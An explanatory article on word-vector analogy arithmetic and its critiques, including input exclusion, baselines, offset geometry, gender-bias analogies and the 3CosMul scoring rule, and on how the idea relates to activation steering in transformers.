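# Word-embedding analogy arithmetic, its critiques, and what carries over to transformer activations

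## What is analogy arithmetic, and why is it cited as precedent for adding vectors inside language models?

Analogy arithmetic is a method of completing word analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A program stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary. To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", it takes the vector for *king*, subtracts the vector for *man*, adds the vector for *woman*, and finds the word whose vector is closest to the result. Researchers reported in 2013 that this word is *queen*, and the example became the standard demonstration of what word vectors can do. About ten years later, researchers began adding vectors to the internal states of large language models to change what the models write, and some cited the 2013 result as a precedent. Both methods use vector addition, but whether they have anything else in common depends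 on what kind of vector each one uses and what happens to the sum afterwards.

### Word vectors, offsets and parallelograms

A static word embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, so *bank* has the same vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Programs such as word2vec (Google, 2013) and GloVe (Stanford, 2014) learn these vectors from large bodies of text, using only which words occur near each other. *Coffee* and *tea* both occur near *cup* and *drink*, so training gives them similar vectors. A typical vector has several hundred numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning on its own.

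The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (4, 1) and (8, 2) have a cosine of 1.

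An analogy has the form a : a* :: b : b*, read "a is to a* as b is to b*", where b* is the missing word. The offset of the first pair is the vector difference a* − a. If both pairs have the same offset, the four words form a parallelogram, and b* equals b − a + a*. Real vectors never fit exactly, so the standard scoring rule, which later researchers named 3CosAdd, picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with b − a + a*.

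A made-up two-dimensional embedding shows the steps. Let *man* be (4, 1), *woman* (2, 3), *king* (6, 2), *queen* (4, 5) and *prince* (5, 2). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (−2, 2), and adding it to *king* gives (4, 4). No word has that exact vector, so the rule returns the word with the highest cosine to it. The cosine is 0.994 for *queen*, 0.981 for *woman*, 0.919 for *prince* and 0.894 for *king*, so the rule returns *queen*. The offset from *king* to *queen* is (−2, 3), so the four words do not form an exact parallelogram. The rule can return the correct word even when the two offsets differ, because that word only needs a higher cosine than the other candidates.

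### From animal names to word2vec

The parallelogram model of analogy began as a theory of human reasoning, forty years before word2vec. *A Model for Analogical Reasoning* (Rumelhart and Abrahamson, 1973) treated concepts as points in a space where the distance between two concepts represents how dissimilar people judge them to be. For an analogy of the form "a is to b as a* is to what?", the ideal answer is the point b − a + a*, and people are more likely to choose an option the closer it lies to that point.

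To test this, Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a space with known coordinates from a 1969 study by the psychologist Nancy Henley, who had asked people to rate the dissimilarity of every pair among 30 mammals and fitted the ratings into three dimensions. They drew animals at random to make 30 problems, such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, and gave each problem four options at increasing distances from the ideal point. Thirty-five students ranked the options. The nearest option received 70.9% of first places, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A formula in which an option's appeal falls exponentially with distance closely predicted how many first places each option received, with a correlation of 0.933. A second experiment, which tested whether different problems with the same ideal point produce the same pattern of choices, also supported the model.

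That is fairly good evidence about a small, tidy domain. The space came from human similarity judgments and covered only one category, and the experimenters deliberately spaced out the options.

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig applied the same arithmetic to vectors learned from text. The vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a program that reads a text word by word and predicts what comes next. Nobody had trained it on analogies. They tested vectors of 80, 320 and 640 numbers, and a 1,600-number composite of several systems. On syntactic questions, which ask for a grammatical form (*big* is to *bigger* as *small* is to what?), the composite answered 39.6% correctly. This was a hard test, because the program had to find the one right word in its entire vocabulary.

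Mikolov pursued the idea at Google with faster methods. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two training schemes that word2vec made popular. The continuous bag-of-words scheme (CBOW) averages the vectors of the four words on each side of a gap and learns to predict the missing word. Skip-gram takes one word and learns to predict its neighbours, with more weight on the nearer ones.

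The same paper introduced the benchmark now known as the Google test set, with 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions over 14 relations. The semantic relations include capitals, currencies and male–female pairs, and the syntactic ones include plurals, comparatives and past tenses. An answer is correct only if it matches the expected word exactly, so a synonym is marked wrong. The program also excludes the question's three words from the candidate answers. The paper mentions this rule in parentheses, but it affects the scores considerably.

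| Vectors | Numbers per vector | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 9% | 36% |
| CBOW | 640 | 320 million | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 640 | 320 million | 55% | 59% |
| CBOW | 1,000 | 6 billion | 57.3% | 68.9% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1% | 65.1% |

The published examples include some errors. From *copper* and its symbol *Cu*, the arithmetic correctly produced *Zn* for *zinc* and *Au* for *gold*, but it produced *plutonium* for *uranium*. From *Japan* and *sushi*, it produced *bratwurst* for Germany but *tapas* for France. Mikolov and colleagues put the accuracy of these examples at about 60% by exact match. They also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points. Researchers later used averaging in steering too.

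The test set weights its categories unevenly. Its makers listed word pairs by hand and then joined the pairs into questions, so a long list yields far more questions than a short one. A single list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions, more than a quarter of the semantic half, so an overall score partly measures knowledge of American geography. *Google analogy test set (State of the art)*, a table of published results from the Association for Computational Linguistics, at least reports semantic and syntactic scores separately.

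The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016, corrects the imbalance and is much harder. It has 40 relations, ten in each of four groups: inflection (*cat*, *cats*), word formation (*happy*, *unhappy*), facts about the world, and relations of meaning such as synonymy.

Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, call these two probably the best-known English analogy benchmarks in language technology, but object that both consist largely of word-form questions. Anyone can complete *try : trying :: zoop : ?* without knowing what *zoop* means. This objection is fair for tests of reasoning but weaker for tests of vectors, because a word2vec vector contains no information about spelling. If the arithmetic gets from *walk* to *walking*, it must rely on the contexts in which the two words appear.

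### What a transformer holds in place of a word vector

Giving each word one fixed vector limits what the vectors can represent. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) noted that the meanings of *Canada* and *Air* can't easily be combined to get the airline Air Canada, and that word vectors don't account for word order. To handle phrases like this one, they learned separate vectors for common phrases. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, instead compute a new vector for each word in each text.

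A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It starts by looking up a vector for each token in a table, and at this point it resembles a static embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2-XL, the 2019 OpenAI model in which much of the early steering work took place, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per vector. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it:

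new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Unlike word2vec, a transformer has no single vector for *king*. Its hidden state at that word depends on the layer and the preceding text, and also carries information the model has computed about the next word. But transformer layers already add their outputs to the residual stream, and a researcher can add a vector in the same way. This is a reason to try vector addition in transformers that doesn't depend on word2vec.

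### How steering research came to cite word vectors

The term "steering vector" goes back to Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They froze a small GPT-2 model and used gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) to search for a vector that would make the model produce a chosen sentence when added to its hidden states. They found such vectors for many restaurant reviews, then subtracted the average vector of 100 negative sentences from the average vector of 100 positive ones. When they added 1.5 times this difference to the vector of a new negative sentence, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty".

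This is essentially offset arithmetic, and Subramani and colleagues use the terms "vector arithmetic" and "offset vector". But they cite no paper by Mikolov. Their precedents are systems that compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct it, in which others had already shifted sentiment by adding an offset. So the practice did not come directly from the *king* and *queen* analogy.

A second source of the idea lies outside language. In early 2023 Alex Turner described experiments on a small network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Turner ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the internal activations without cheese from those with it. For example, if the activations were just two numbers, (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the "cheese vector" would be (1, 1). The real vector has 32,768 numbers, and subtracting it from the network's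 activations often made the mouse nearly ignore the cheese. A "top-right vector", computed in a similar way, drew the mouse to the top-right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues later wrote up this work in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), taking the term "steering vector" from Subramani and colleagues.

In the maze experiments, adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse keener on cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector did next to nothing. Turner had no explanation. In a true parallelogram, if adding an offset leads from *king* to *queen*, subtracting it leads back. The maze results show that a difference of activations can change behaviour without acting like a word offset, though the maze network is not a transformer, so the failure need not recur in language models.

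The link to word vectors becomes explicit with Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*. Their method needs no search. They write two contrasting prompts, for instance "Love" and "Hate", run the model on both, and record the hidden states h₊ and h₋ at one chosen layer. They then add the scaled difference to the hidden states h of a third prompt while the model processes it:

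h + c (h₊ − h₋)

The coefficient c, typically between 3 and 15, sets the strength of the added vector, and the remaining layers run as usual. In the paper's examples, adding the vector shifts the sentiment or topic of GPT-2-XL's output.

Under the heading "Latent space arithmetic", Turner and colleagues list two forerunners. One is work on image generators, where adding a "smile" vector makes a generated face smile. The other is word2vec. They write that its vector arithmetic "can capture some parts of semantic reasoning", give analogies as the example, and cite two of Mikolov's 2013 papers. They say their own method differs because it computes its vectors by running the model instead of learning them, works on activations rather than embeddings or weights, and lets the user specify the change in plain language.

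The citation is modest and historically unobjectionable. But computed and learned vectors differ less than they seem to. Although training produced the word vectors, the offset between *man* and *woman* comes from subtraction, as h₊ − h₋ does, and training also produced GPT-2's weights. The important differences are in how the two methods use the offset and what counts as success. Analogy arithmetic uses each offset once, at its natural length, and then looks up the nearest word. Activation addition makes the offset several times longer and adds it to the activations, which then pass through dozens of further layers that can amplify it, distort it or leave it with little effect. An analogy question has one right answer in the whole vocabulary, whereas a steering experiment may succeed if the text shifts towards a topic such as weddings.

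Turner and colleagues also count their results as evidence that the model's representations are compositional, meaning built from parts that combine. This is a bolder conclusion because it is about how the model stores information, rather than what a person can do to the model.

### Three separate claims

Someone who cites *king − man + woman* to support work on transformers may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

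One claim is that hidden states form parallelograms, meaning that the difference between the hidden states for *king* and *queen* is roughly the same as the difference for *man* and *woman*. This is the closest counterpart to the 2013 word-embedding finding. A researcher can test it by recording and measuring hidden states, without changing how the model runs. The researcher must choose which layer to read and which sentence to put the words in, choices that static embeddings don't require.

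**The model computes relations by adding a vector.** When GPT-2 completes "The capital of France is", some layer may add a vector that turns a representation of France into one of Paris. Every layer adds something by design, so the claim is informative only if the added vector is nearly the same for other countries, such as Poland or Japan. Static embeddings offer no precedent for this claim, because word2vec is just a table of numbers once training ends, and the experimenter does the arithmetic.

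**A person can add an offset to change the output.** This claim is about control, and it can be tested by checking what the model writes. Control is possible without parallelograms. Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to find vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce chosen sentences almost perfectly, without using any pairs of related words or prompts. Parallelograms also don't guarantee control, because hidden states could line up neatly along a direction that the later layers don't use, and adding an offset along it would then change the output very little.

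## Why does the arithmetic usually return one of the words it was given?

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) report in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* that in Google's published word2vec vectors, the word closest to *king* − *man* + *woman* is *king*. *Queen* is the closest candidate only when the three given words are barred as answers, a rule called input exclusion. Scores are far lower on the honest test, which drops this rule.

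### How much of the score comes from the offset?

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the arithmetic with and without exclusion on three sets of skip-gram vectors trained on the same text, a large web crawl plus a 2013 copy of the English Wikipedia. The sets differed only in whether training took into account two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side (the context window). The questions came from the Google test set, and Linzen scored each of its 14 relations separately.

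When no words were excluded from the candidate answers, the word nearest to b − a + a* was b in 93% of questions and a* in 5%, so at most 2% of the answers could have been right. For example, given *debug : debugging :: scream : ?*, the arithmetic typically returns *scream*. The nearest word was never a, as expected, because the sum subtracts that vector.

With the three words excluded, accuracy on the five-word-window vectors was 60% on average, from 13% on the worst relation to 90% on the best. But exclusion can produce right answers by itself. If b* happens to be the nearest neighbour of b, then barring b is enough, and the offset hardly matters. To find out how often this happens, Linzen ran three simpler rules, all with the given words excluded:

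- ONLY-B ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of b.
- IGNORE-A leaves out a and returns the word closest to b + a*.
- ADD-OPPOSITE moves in the wrong direction, returning the word closest to b − (a* − a).

On plurals, ONLY-B was correct on 70% of questions, and ADD-OPPOSITE was still correct on 45%. A noun's plural is often so much closer to the noun than any other word is that moving the vector in the wrong direction can still return the plural. A high score on plurals is therefore weak evidence that English plurals share an offset.

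Other relations look better for the arithmetic. Linzen reported the overall score for each set of vectors and its margin over two of the baselines, from which the baselines' own averages follow by subtraction:

| Context window | Standard rule | IGNORE-A | ONLY-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

Using the offset scores 33 to 42 percentage points higher than simply returning the nearest neighbour of b, so the offset clearly carries information about the relation. The vectors with the two-word window have the lowest total score but the largest margin over both baselines. Choosing among the three sets of vectors by total score would therefore favour the five-word window, even though the two-word window gives the best evidence for consistent offsets.

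Linzen also reversed every question, so that *debug : debugging :: scream : ?* became *debugging : debug :: screaming : ?*. The reversed question uses the same offset with the opposite sign, so both directions would work equally well if the four words formed a parallelogram. Accuracy fell in most relations, by 11 points on average, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Much of that last drop occurs because several cities share a state. The sum that starts from *Texas* lands on one point, which can't be closest to both *Houston* and *Dallas*.

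Accuracy on the common capitals fell from 90% to 53%, which is harder to explain away because each country in the list has one capital. Linzen's explanation is that some words have more crowded neighbourhoods than others. Across the 14 relations, the change in the standard rule's accuracy on reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change in accuracy of ONLY-B, a baseline that never uses the offset. The change in ONLY-B's accuracy could therefore be used to predict fairly well where the standard rule would get worse.

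### The honest test on other vectors

Linzen's 93% comes from one family of vectors, and some widely used ones do better. In *The word analogy testing caveat*, Schluter (2018) tested the published GloVe vectors on the Google test set. With 300 numbers per vector, accuracy fell from 71.85% to 19.42% when the given words were eligible as answers. When the program wrongly returned a given word, that word was b in 99% of cases. With 50 numbers per vector, accuracy fell from 46.24% to 30.43%, so the larger vectors scored higher on the usual test but lower when the given words were eligible.

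*Abelian Neural Networks* (Abe, Maehara and Sato, 2021) reports nearly the same drop for Google's word2vec vectors, from 73.59% to 20.64%, in a preliminary experiment. Nissim and colleagues found a smaller drop with the multiplicative scoring rule, 3CosMul, from 73% to 45% averaged over relations.

The results are similar on BATS, the harder and better-balanced benchmark. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) tested GloVe on it without excluding any words from the possible answers. The most common answer was b in all four groups of relations. In the groups for word formation and facts about the world, a* also came up, in under 30% of questions. The correct word came up about as rarely as a did.

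Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, ran both versions on BATS for six embeddings. Two of these were the token lookup tables of the transformers BERT and GPT-2, which count as static embeddings. Four of the six appear here:

| Vectors | Version | Inflection | Word formation | Facts | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | inputs excluded | 68.6% | 15.8% | 19.8% | 6.3% |
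| word2vec | honest | 9.9% | 0.5% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GloVe | inputs excluded | 64.5% | 16.7% | 28.1% | 8.0% |
| GloVe | honest | 22.4% | 2.2% | 12.2% | 0.8% |
| BERT tokens | inputs excluded | 56.8% | 28.8% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| BERT tokens | honest | 1.8% | 22.9% | 7.3% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 tokens | inputs excluded | 11.9% | 35.9% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-2 tokens | honest | 1.9% | 24.8% | 5.0% | 1.1% |

Word2vec scores best on inflection, but its accuracy also drops most there. On word formation, the BERT and GPT-2 tables keep most of their accuracy, while word2vec and GloVe lose almost all of theirs.

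### When exclusion bars the right answer

Some entries in the facts column rise when the given words become eligible. This reflects the opposite fault of input exclusion, which sometimes rules out the correct answer. In *snow : white :: sugar : ?*, for example, the answer is *white*, which the program may not return. Rogers and colleagues found the problem when accuracy on BATS, which generally improved as a* and b* became more similar, dropped once their similarity reached 0.9. They traced the drop to questions in which a* and b* are the same word, and name four relations that contain them: countries and languages, things and colours, animals and their young, and animals and their shelters.

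Grammar, too, produces analogies whose correct answer is one of the given words. Abe and colleagues give the examples *do : did :: split : split* and *apple : apples :: deer : deer*. Nissim and colleagues give a geographical example, *Singapore*, which names both a country and its capital.

The higher honest scores on facts don't necessarily mean that the arithmetic works better there. When several pairs in a relation share an answer, the correct answer is sometimes a*, the answer already given in the example. Excluding the input words makes those questions impossible to answer correctly. On the honest test, which allows those words, a program that tends to return a* whatever the question will tend to get them right.

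### Are the offsets too short, or do they point in different directions?

Researchers disagree about why b ranks first. Rogers and colleagues argue that the offset is usually too small to move b to another word. They cite Linzen's results for plurals, where the full arithmetic improved on ONLY-B by only about ten points. If *cat* and *cats* have almost the same vector, subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing to add to *dog*. Schluter also concludes from the GloVe results that the two words of the example pair nearly cancel out.

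Fournier and colleagues reply that short offsets can't be the cause. The offsets within a relation have similar lengths, so if the offset from *dog* to *dogs* is long enough to get from one word to the other, the offset from *cat* to *cats* should be as well. They also found that the offsets in word2vec are about as long as the word vectors. They attribute the problem to the offsets not being parallel enough.

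The geometry is simplest when every word vector has length 1, as it does in most analogy programs. Write o_a for the offset a* − a and o_b for b* − b. The arithmetic lands on b + o_a. The correct word has a higher cosine with this point than b does when

(b + o_a) · b* > (b + o_a) · b

since b and b* have the same length and the length of b + o_a affects both sides equally. Moving everything to the left gives (b + o_a) · o_b > 0, or

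b · o_b + o_a · o_b > 0

The first term equals b · b* − b · b, which is cos(b, b*) − 1. So b* beats b only if

o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

Fournier and colleagues give the condition that the agreement between the offsets has to make up for the distance between the two words.

Another step turns it into an angle. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of o_b is 2 − 2 cos(b, b*), so the right-hand side is half of |o_b|². If θ is the angle between the two offsets, the left-hand side is |o_a| |o_b| cos θ. Dividing both sides by |o_a| |o_b| leaves

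cos θ > |o_b| / (2 |o_a|)

When the offsets have equal length, the right-hand side is 1/2, so the offsets must lie within 60 degrees of each other. Geometrically, adding o_a must move b more than halfway towards b*. Otherwise the result is still closer to b than to b*.

The 60-degree limit applies to any two offsets of equal length, whether long or short. If *cat* and *cats* are very close together and *dog* and *dogs* are equally close, the arithmetic needs only a small step. Even pairs this similar have sizeable offsets, since two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 are 0.45 apart. Length matters only when one offset is longer than the other. If o_a is no more than half as long as o_b, the required cosine is at least 1, so b* cannot be closer than b to the result at any angle. The argument of Rogers and colleagues therefore applies to pairs whose offsets differ greatly in length, but it does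 not explain a failure rate above 90%.

The arithmetic usually returns an input word because offsets from the same relation aren't parallel enough. In word2vec, the average cosine between two such offsets is about 0.30 for inflections, the highest of the four BATS groups. Offsets of equal length need a cosine above 0.5 for the result to land closer to the right answer than to the word the offset was added to. The few pairs of offsets that are much more parallel than average can still produce right answers, which fits the honest score of 9.9%, where input words are allowed as answers.

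A possible remedy is to multiply o_a by a number k, which lowers the required cosine from 1/2 to 1/(2k). For an average cosine of 0.30, k would have to be about 1.7. But a longer offset also moves the sum towards other words, particularly a*.

A made-up example shows both effects. Let *cat*, *cats*, *dog* and *dogs* have vectors of length 1 with these cosines:

- 0.7 between *cat* and *cats*, and between *dog* and *dogs*
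- 0.4 between *dog* and *cat*, and between *dog* and *cats*
- 0.5 between *cats* and *dogs*
- 0.32 between *cat* and *dogs*

Both offsets have length √0.6, or about 0.77. Their product o_a · o_b is 0.5 − 0.32 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.18, so the cosine between them is 0.18/0.6 = 0.30, an angle of about 73 degrees. The condition requires more than 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and 0.18 falls short. These are the cosines between *dog* + k(*cats* − *cat*) and each candidate:

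| k | *dog* | *dogs* | *cats* | Answer on the honest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.55 | *dog* |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 | *dogs* |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.51 | *cats* |

The right answer ranks first only when k is between about 1.67 and 2.5. If k is lower, the program returns a word from the question, and if k is higher, it returns a word from the example. In a real vocabulary, thousands of other words could also rank first.

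At k = 1, the sum is a long way from *dog*, about 38 degrees, but every other word is even further from the sum. Fournier and colleagues likewise conclude from Linzen's result that the offset moves b into a region far from the whole vocabulary, where b is still the closest word. With *dog* excluded, *dogs* comes first at k = 1 by a wide margin, and an ordinary analogy test counts the answer as correct.

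The limits on k in this example don't carry over directly to activation addition, which involves no search for the nearest word.

### Would a person rule out the given words too?

Input exclusion can reasonably be defended as a convention of the puzzle, since someone who understands the question "man is to woman as king is to what?" would never answer "king". Linzen accepts this defence and agrees that the convention improves a program's answers, but objects to what people conclude from the improved score. Once the programmer has built in a rule about which answers make sense, a correct answer is no longer good evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

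The defence holds if the goal is to solve analogies, but not if it is to show that word vectors form parallelograms. In the example above, excluding the input words gives a correct answer although the two offsets are 73 degrees apart. Ordinary analogy scores can therefore be high even when the offsets are far from parallel.

Abe and colleagues tried changing the arithmetic instead of restricting the answers. They trained an invertible neural network φ (one whose effect can be undone exactly) to transform the word vectors, so that the addition and subtraction take place in the transformed space:

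answer = φ⁻¹(φ(b) − φ(a) + φ(a*))

A network was trained on 60% of the word pairs in BATS to reshape the word2vec space, then tested on pairs it had not seen. With the input words allowed as answers, accuracy rose from 5.3% with ordinary addition to 20.8% with the network, and accuracy on inflections rose from 11.1% to 48.3%. Word2vec vectors evidently contain much of the information needed to find the right word without excluding the input words. But the network had to learn from examples how to reshape the space, so the improvement doesn't support the claim that relations are already constant offsets in the original vectors.

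### What training does and does not promise

Schluter's more basic objection is that nothing in the training of word vectors gives a reason to expect parallelograms. Learning from neighbouring words explains why *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* end up near each other, and why *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish* do, but not why *Dane* should sit in the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* does relative to *French*.

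Schluter supports this with a thought experiment in which the vectors for nationalities are shuffled, so that *Dane* gets the vector of *Frenchman* and so on. The average similarity within the group stays the same because the group contains the same vectors, but the analogies between people and languages are now wrong.

The example proves that tests of similarity within a group can't show whether analogies hold, but it is less convincing as an argument about training. *Dane* and *Danish* both tend to occur near *Denmark* and *Copenhagen*, so a program that predicts neighbouring words would make worse predictions if *Dane* had the vector of *Frenchman*. Training therefore links the members of a pair, though this alone doesn't guarantee equal offsets.

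Schluter also distrusts the diagrams that often accompany analogy results, in which parallel lines connect countries to their capitals. These diagrams usually come from principal component analysis, which flattens vectors into two dimensions while keeping as much of their variation as possible. If the data contain only countries and capitals, the largest difference is likely to be the gap between the two groups. The lines then all cross that gap in roughly the same direction, even if *Paris* is no closer to *France* than to *Poland*. Researchers can separate this effect from a true match between pairs by comparing real pairs with shuffled ones, as Fournier and colleagues did.

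Analogy programs also usually rescale every vector to length 1 before testing, which discards any information in the lengths. When Schluter left the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors at their original lengths, the ordinary Google score fell from 71.85% to 65.32%, while the honest score, which allows the input words as answers, rose from 19.42% to 25.94%. Rescaling the vectors and excluding the input words therefore both raise the published score.

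### What exclusion did to claims about gender bias

The best-known consequence of input exclusion concerns sexism. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) used Google's word2vec vectors to show that analogy arithmetic reproduces gender stereotypes. Besides the analogy in its title, the paper reported that "father" is to "doctor" as "mother" is to "nurse". Both examples spread widely as evidence that language technology learns prejudice from its training text.

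Nissim and colleagues reran well-known examples of this kind with the given words allowed:

| Sum | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *doctor* − *man* + *woman* | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *doctor* − *he* + *she* | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *computer programmer* − *man* + *woman* | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

An unbiased program would presumably answer that man is to doctor as woman is to doctor. The usual code can't return a word it was given, so its failure to give that answer is no evidence of bias. Nissim and colleagues add that the question itself is unclear. *Gynecologist* might be a stereotyped answer about women's jobs or a sensible one about doctors whose patients are women. Their 2019 preprint reports that replacing *woman* with *dog* gives *veterinarian*, even when the given words are allowed, which fits the reading about patients.

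Bolukbasi and colleagues note in their appendix that the closest word is often the starting word itself, which is why the usual definition excludes it. For most of their evidence, they instead started from *she* and *he* alone and searched for pairs of words x and y whose difference is nearly parallel to *she* − *he*. They had to limit the distance between x and y, because otherwise the best partner for the vast majority of words was *her*, which is strongly feminine. Ten crowd workers rated each of the top 150 pairs. At least five of the ten judged 29 pairs stereotyped, including *nurse* and *surgeon*, and 72 appropriate, such as *queen* and *king*.

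This method avoids hand-picked questions, but it can't return the starting word either, because a pair of identical words scores zero. Its answers also depend on settings that nobody can check against a correct result. With *man* and *woman* as the starting pair and the original distance limit, Nissim and colleagues got *nurse* for *doctor* from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, *midwife* from 50,000 and *gynecologist* from 100,000. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used only the 50,000 most frequent words, which excluded *gynecologist*, at number 51,839.

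Researchers can also choose which of the ranked answers to report. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that used analogies to find racial stereotypes, including "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally run the question in reverse, so their result was actually "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found apparently biased examples by looking further down the list of answers. In a later version of the paper, one of the reported words ranked 7,172nd on average when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce it.

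Nissim and colleagues say plainly that word embeddings do encode human prejudice, and none of this shows otherwise. The answer *doctor*, from the test that allows input words as answers, is no better as evidence about bias than *nurse* was from the usual test, which excludes them. The test that allows input words also returns *king* for *king* − *man* + *woman*, which doesn't show that the vectors fail to encode the difference between kings and queens.

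Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how far each occupation's vector lies along the direction from *he* to *she*. This is a better measurement because it involves no search for the nearest word. They compared the results with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are, and the two rankings correlated at 0.51. When they repeated the measurement with GloVe vectors trained on different text, the occupations fell in much the same order (a correlation of 0.81).

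## Does the scoring rule matter, and does the best rule for word vectors also suit language-model vectors?

For word vectors, the scoring rule can matter as much as the vectors. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg kept one set of vectors fixed, replaced a sum in the scoring rule with a product, and raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 29% to 57%. The same change makes almost no difference when the vectors are hidden states from open language models such as LLaMA.

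### What the additive rule computes

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote 3CosAdd as three separate comparisons between words. Let x be a candidate answer, and let every word vector have length 1. Then

cos(x, b − a + a*) = x · (b − a + a*) / |b − a + a*|

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one wins. The numerator expands to x · b − x · a + x · a*, and for vectors of length 1 each of these products is a cosine. The rule therefore picks the word with the highest value of

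cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*)

For *king* − *man* + *woman*, the program searches for a word that is similar to *king* and *woman* and unlike *man*. It never compares one offset with another, and a word can score highest because of a single large similarity.

Levy and Goldberg's example is "London is to England as Baghdad is to ...", where the answer should be *Iraq*. They tried it on two kinds of vectors, both built from about 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The dense vectors were ordinary skip-gram vectors with 600 entries. In the sparse vectors, each entry stands for one context, such as "the next word is *majesty*", and measures how much more often the word occurs in that context than chance would predict. The sparse vectors have hundreds of thousands of entries, but half the words in the vocabulary have at most about 415 nonzero entries.

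The additive rule chose *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city, with both kinds of vectors:

| Vectors | Candidate | Similarity to *England* | Similarity to *London* | Similarity to *Baghdad* | Sum rule | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| Sparse | *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Dense | *Mosul* | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.691 |
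| Dense | *Iraq* | 0.153 | 0.130 | 0.631 | 0.654 | 0.736 |

(Levy and Goldberg print 0.748 and 0.655 for the dense sums, slightly more than the listed similarities add up to.)

*Iraq* is more similar to *England* than *Mosul* is, as expected, since both are countries. But in the dense vectors that difference is only 0.023, while *Mosul* is more similar to *Baghdad* than *Iraq* is by 0.124. A sum counts absolute differences, so the larger difference in similarity to *Baghdad* determines the answer.

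### Multiplying instead of adding

Levy and Goldberg's remedy, 3CosMul, picks the word with the highest value of

cos(x, b) cos(x, a*) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Because the rule multiplies and divides similarities, it compares candidates by the ratios between their similarities. In the sparse vectors, *Iraq* is 1.58 times as similar to *England* as *Mosul* is, but only 0.84 times as similar to *Baghdad*. The first ratio outweighs the second, even after the division by the similarity to *London*, so *Iraq* scores higher than *Mosul*. Taking logarithms turns the score into a sum, ln cos(x, b) + ln cos(x, a*) − ln cos(x, a), without changing the ranking. In this sum, a given difference counts for more between small similarities than between large ones.

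Dense vectors can have negative cosines, and two negative similarities would multiply to a positive score. Levy and Goldberg therefore replace each cosine c with (c + 1)/2 before multiplying. However, the dense figures in their example come from the original cosines. With the replacement, *Mosul* again scores higher, by about 0.868 to 0.831. The similarities to *England* become 0.565 and 0.577, so *Iraq*'s advantage shrinks from a ratio of 1.18 to 1.02. The example illustrates the product rule well for sparse vectors, but not the version they say they ran on dense ones.

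The overall scores fit this. Levy and Goldberg used the Google test set and the MSR set, 8,000 grammatical questions that Mikolov, Yih and Zweig had released in 2013:

| Rule | Vectors | MSR | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3CosAdd (sum) | dense | 53.98% | 62.70% |
| 3CosAdd (sum) | sparse | 29.04% | 45.05% |
| 3CosMul (product) | dense | 59.09% | 66.72% |
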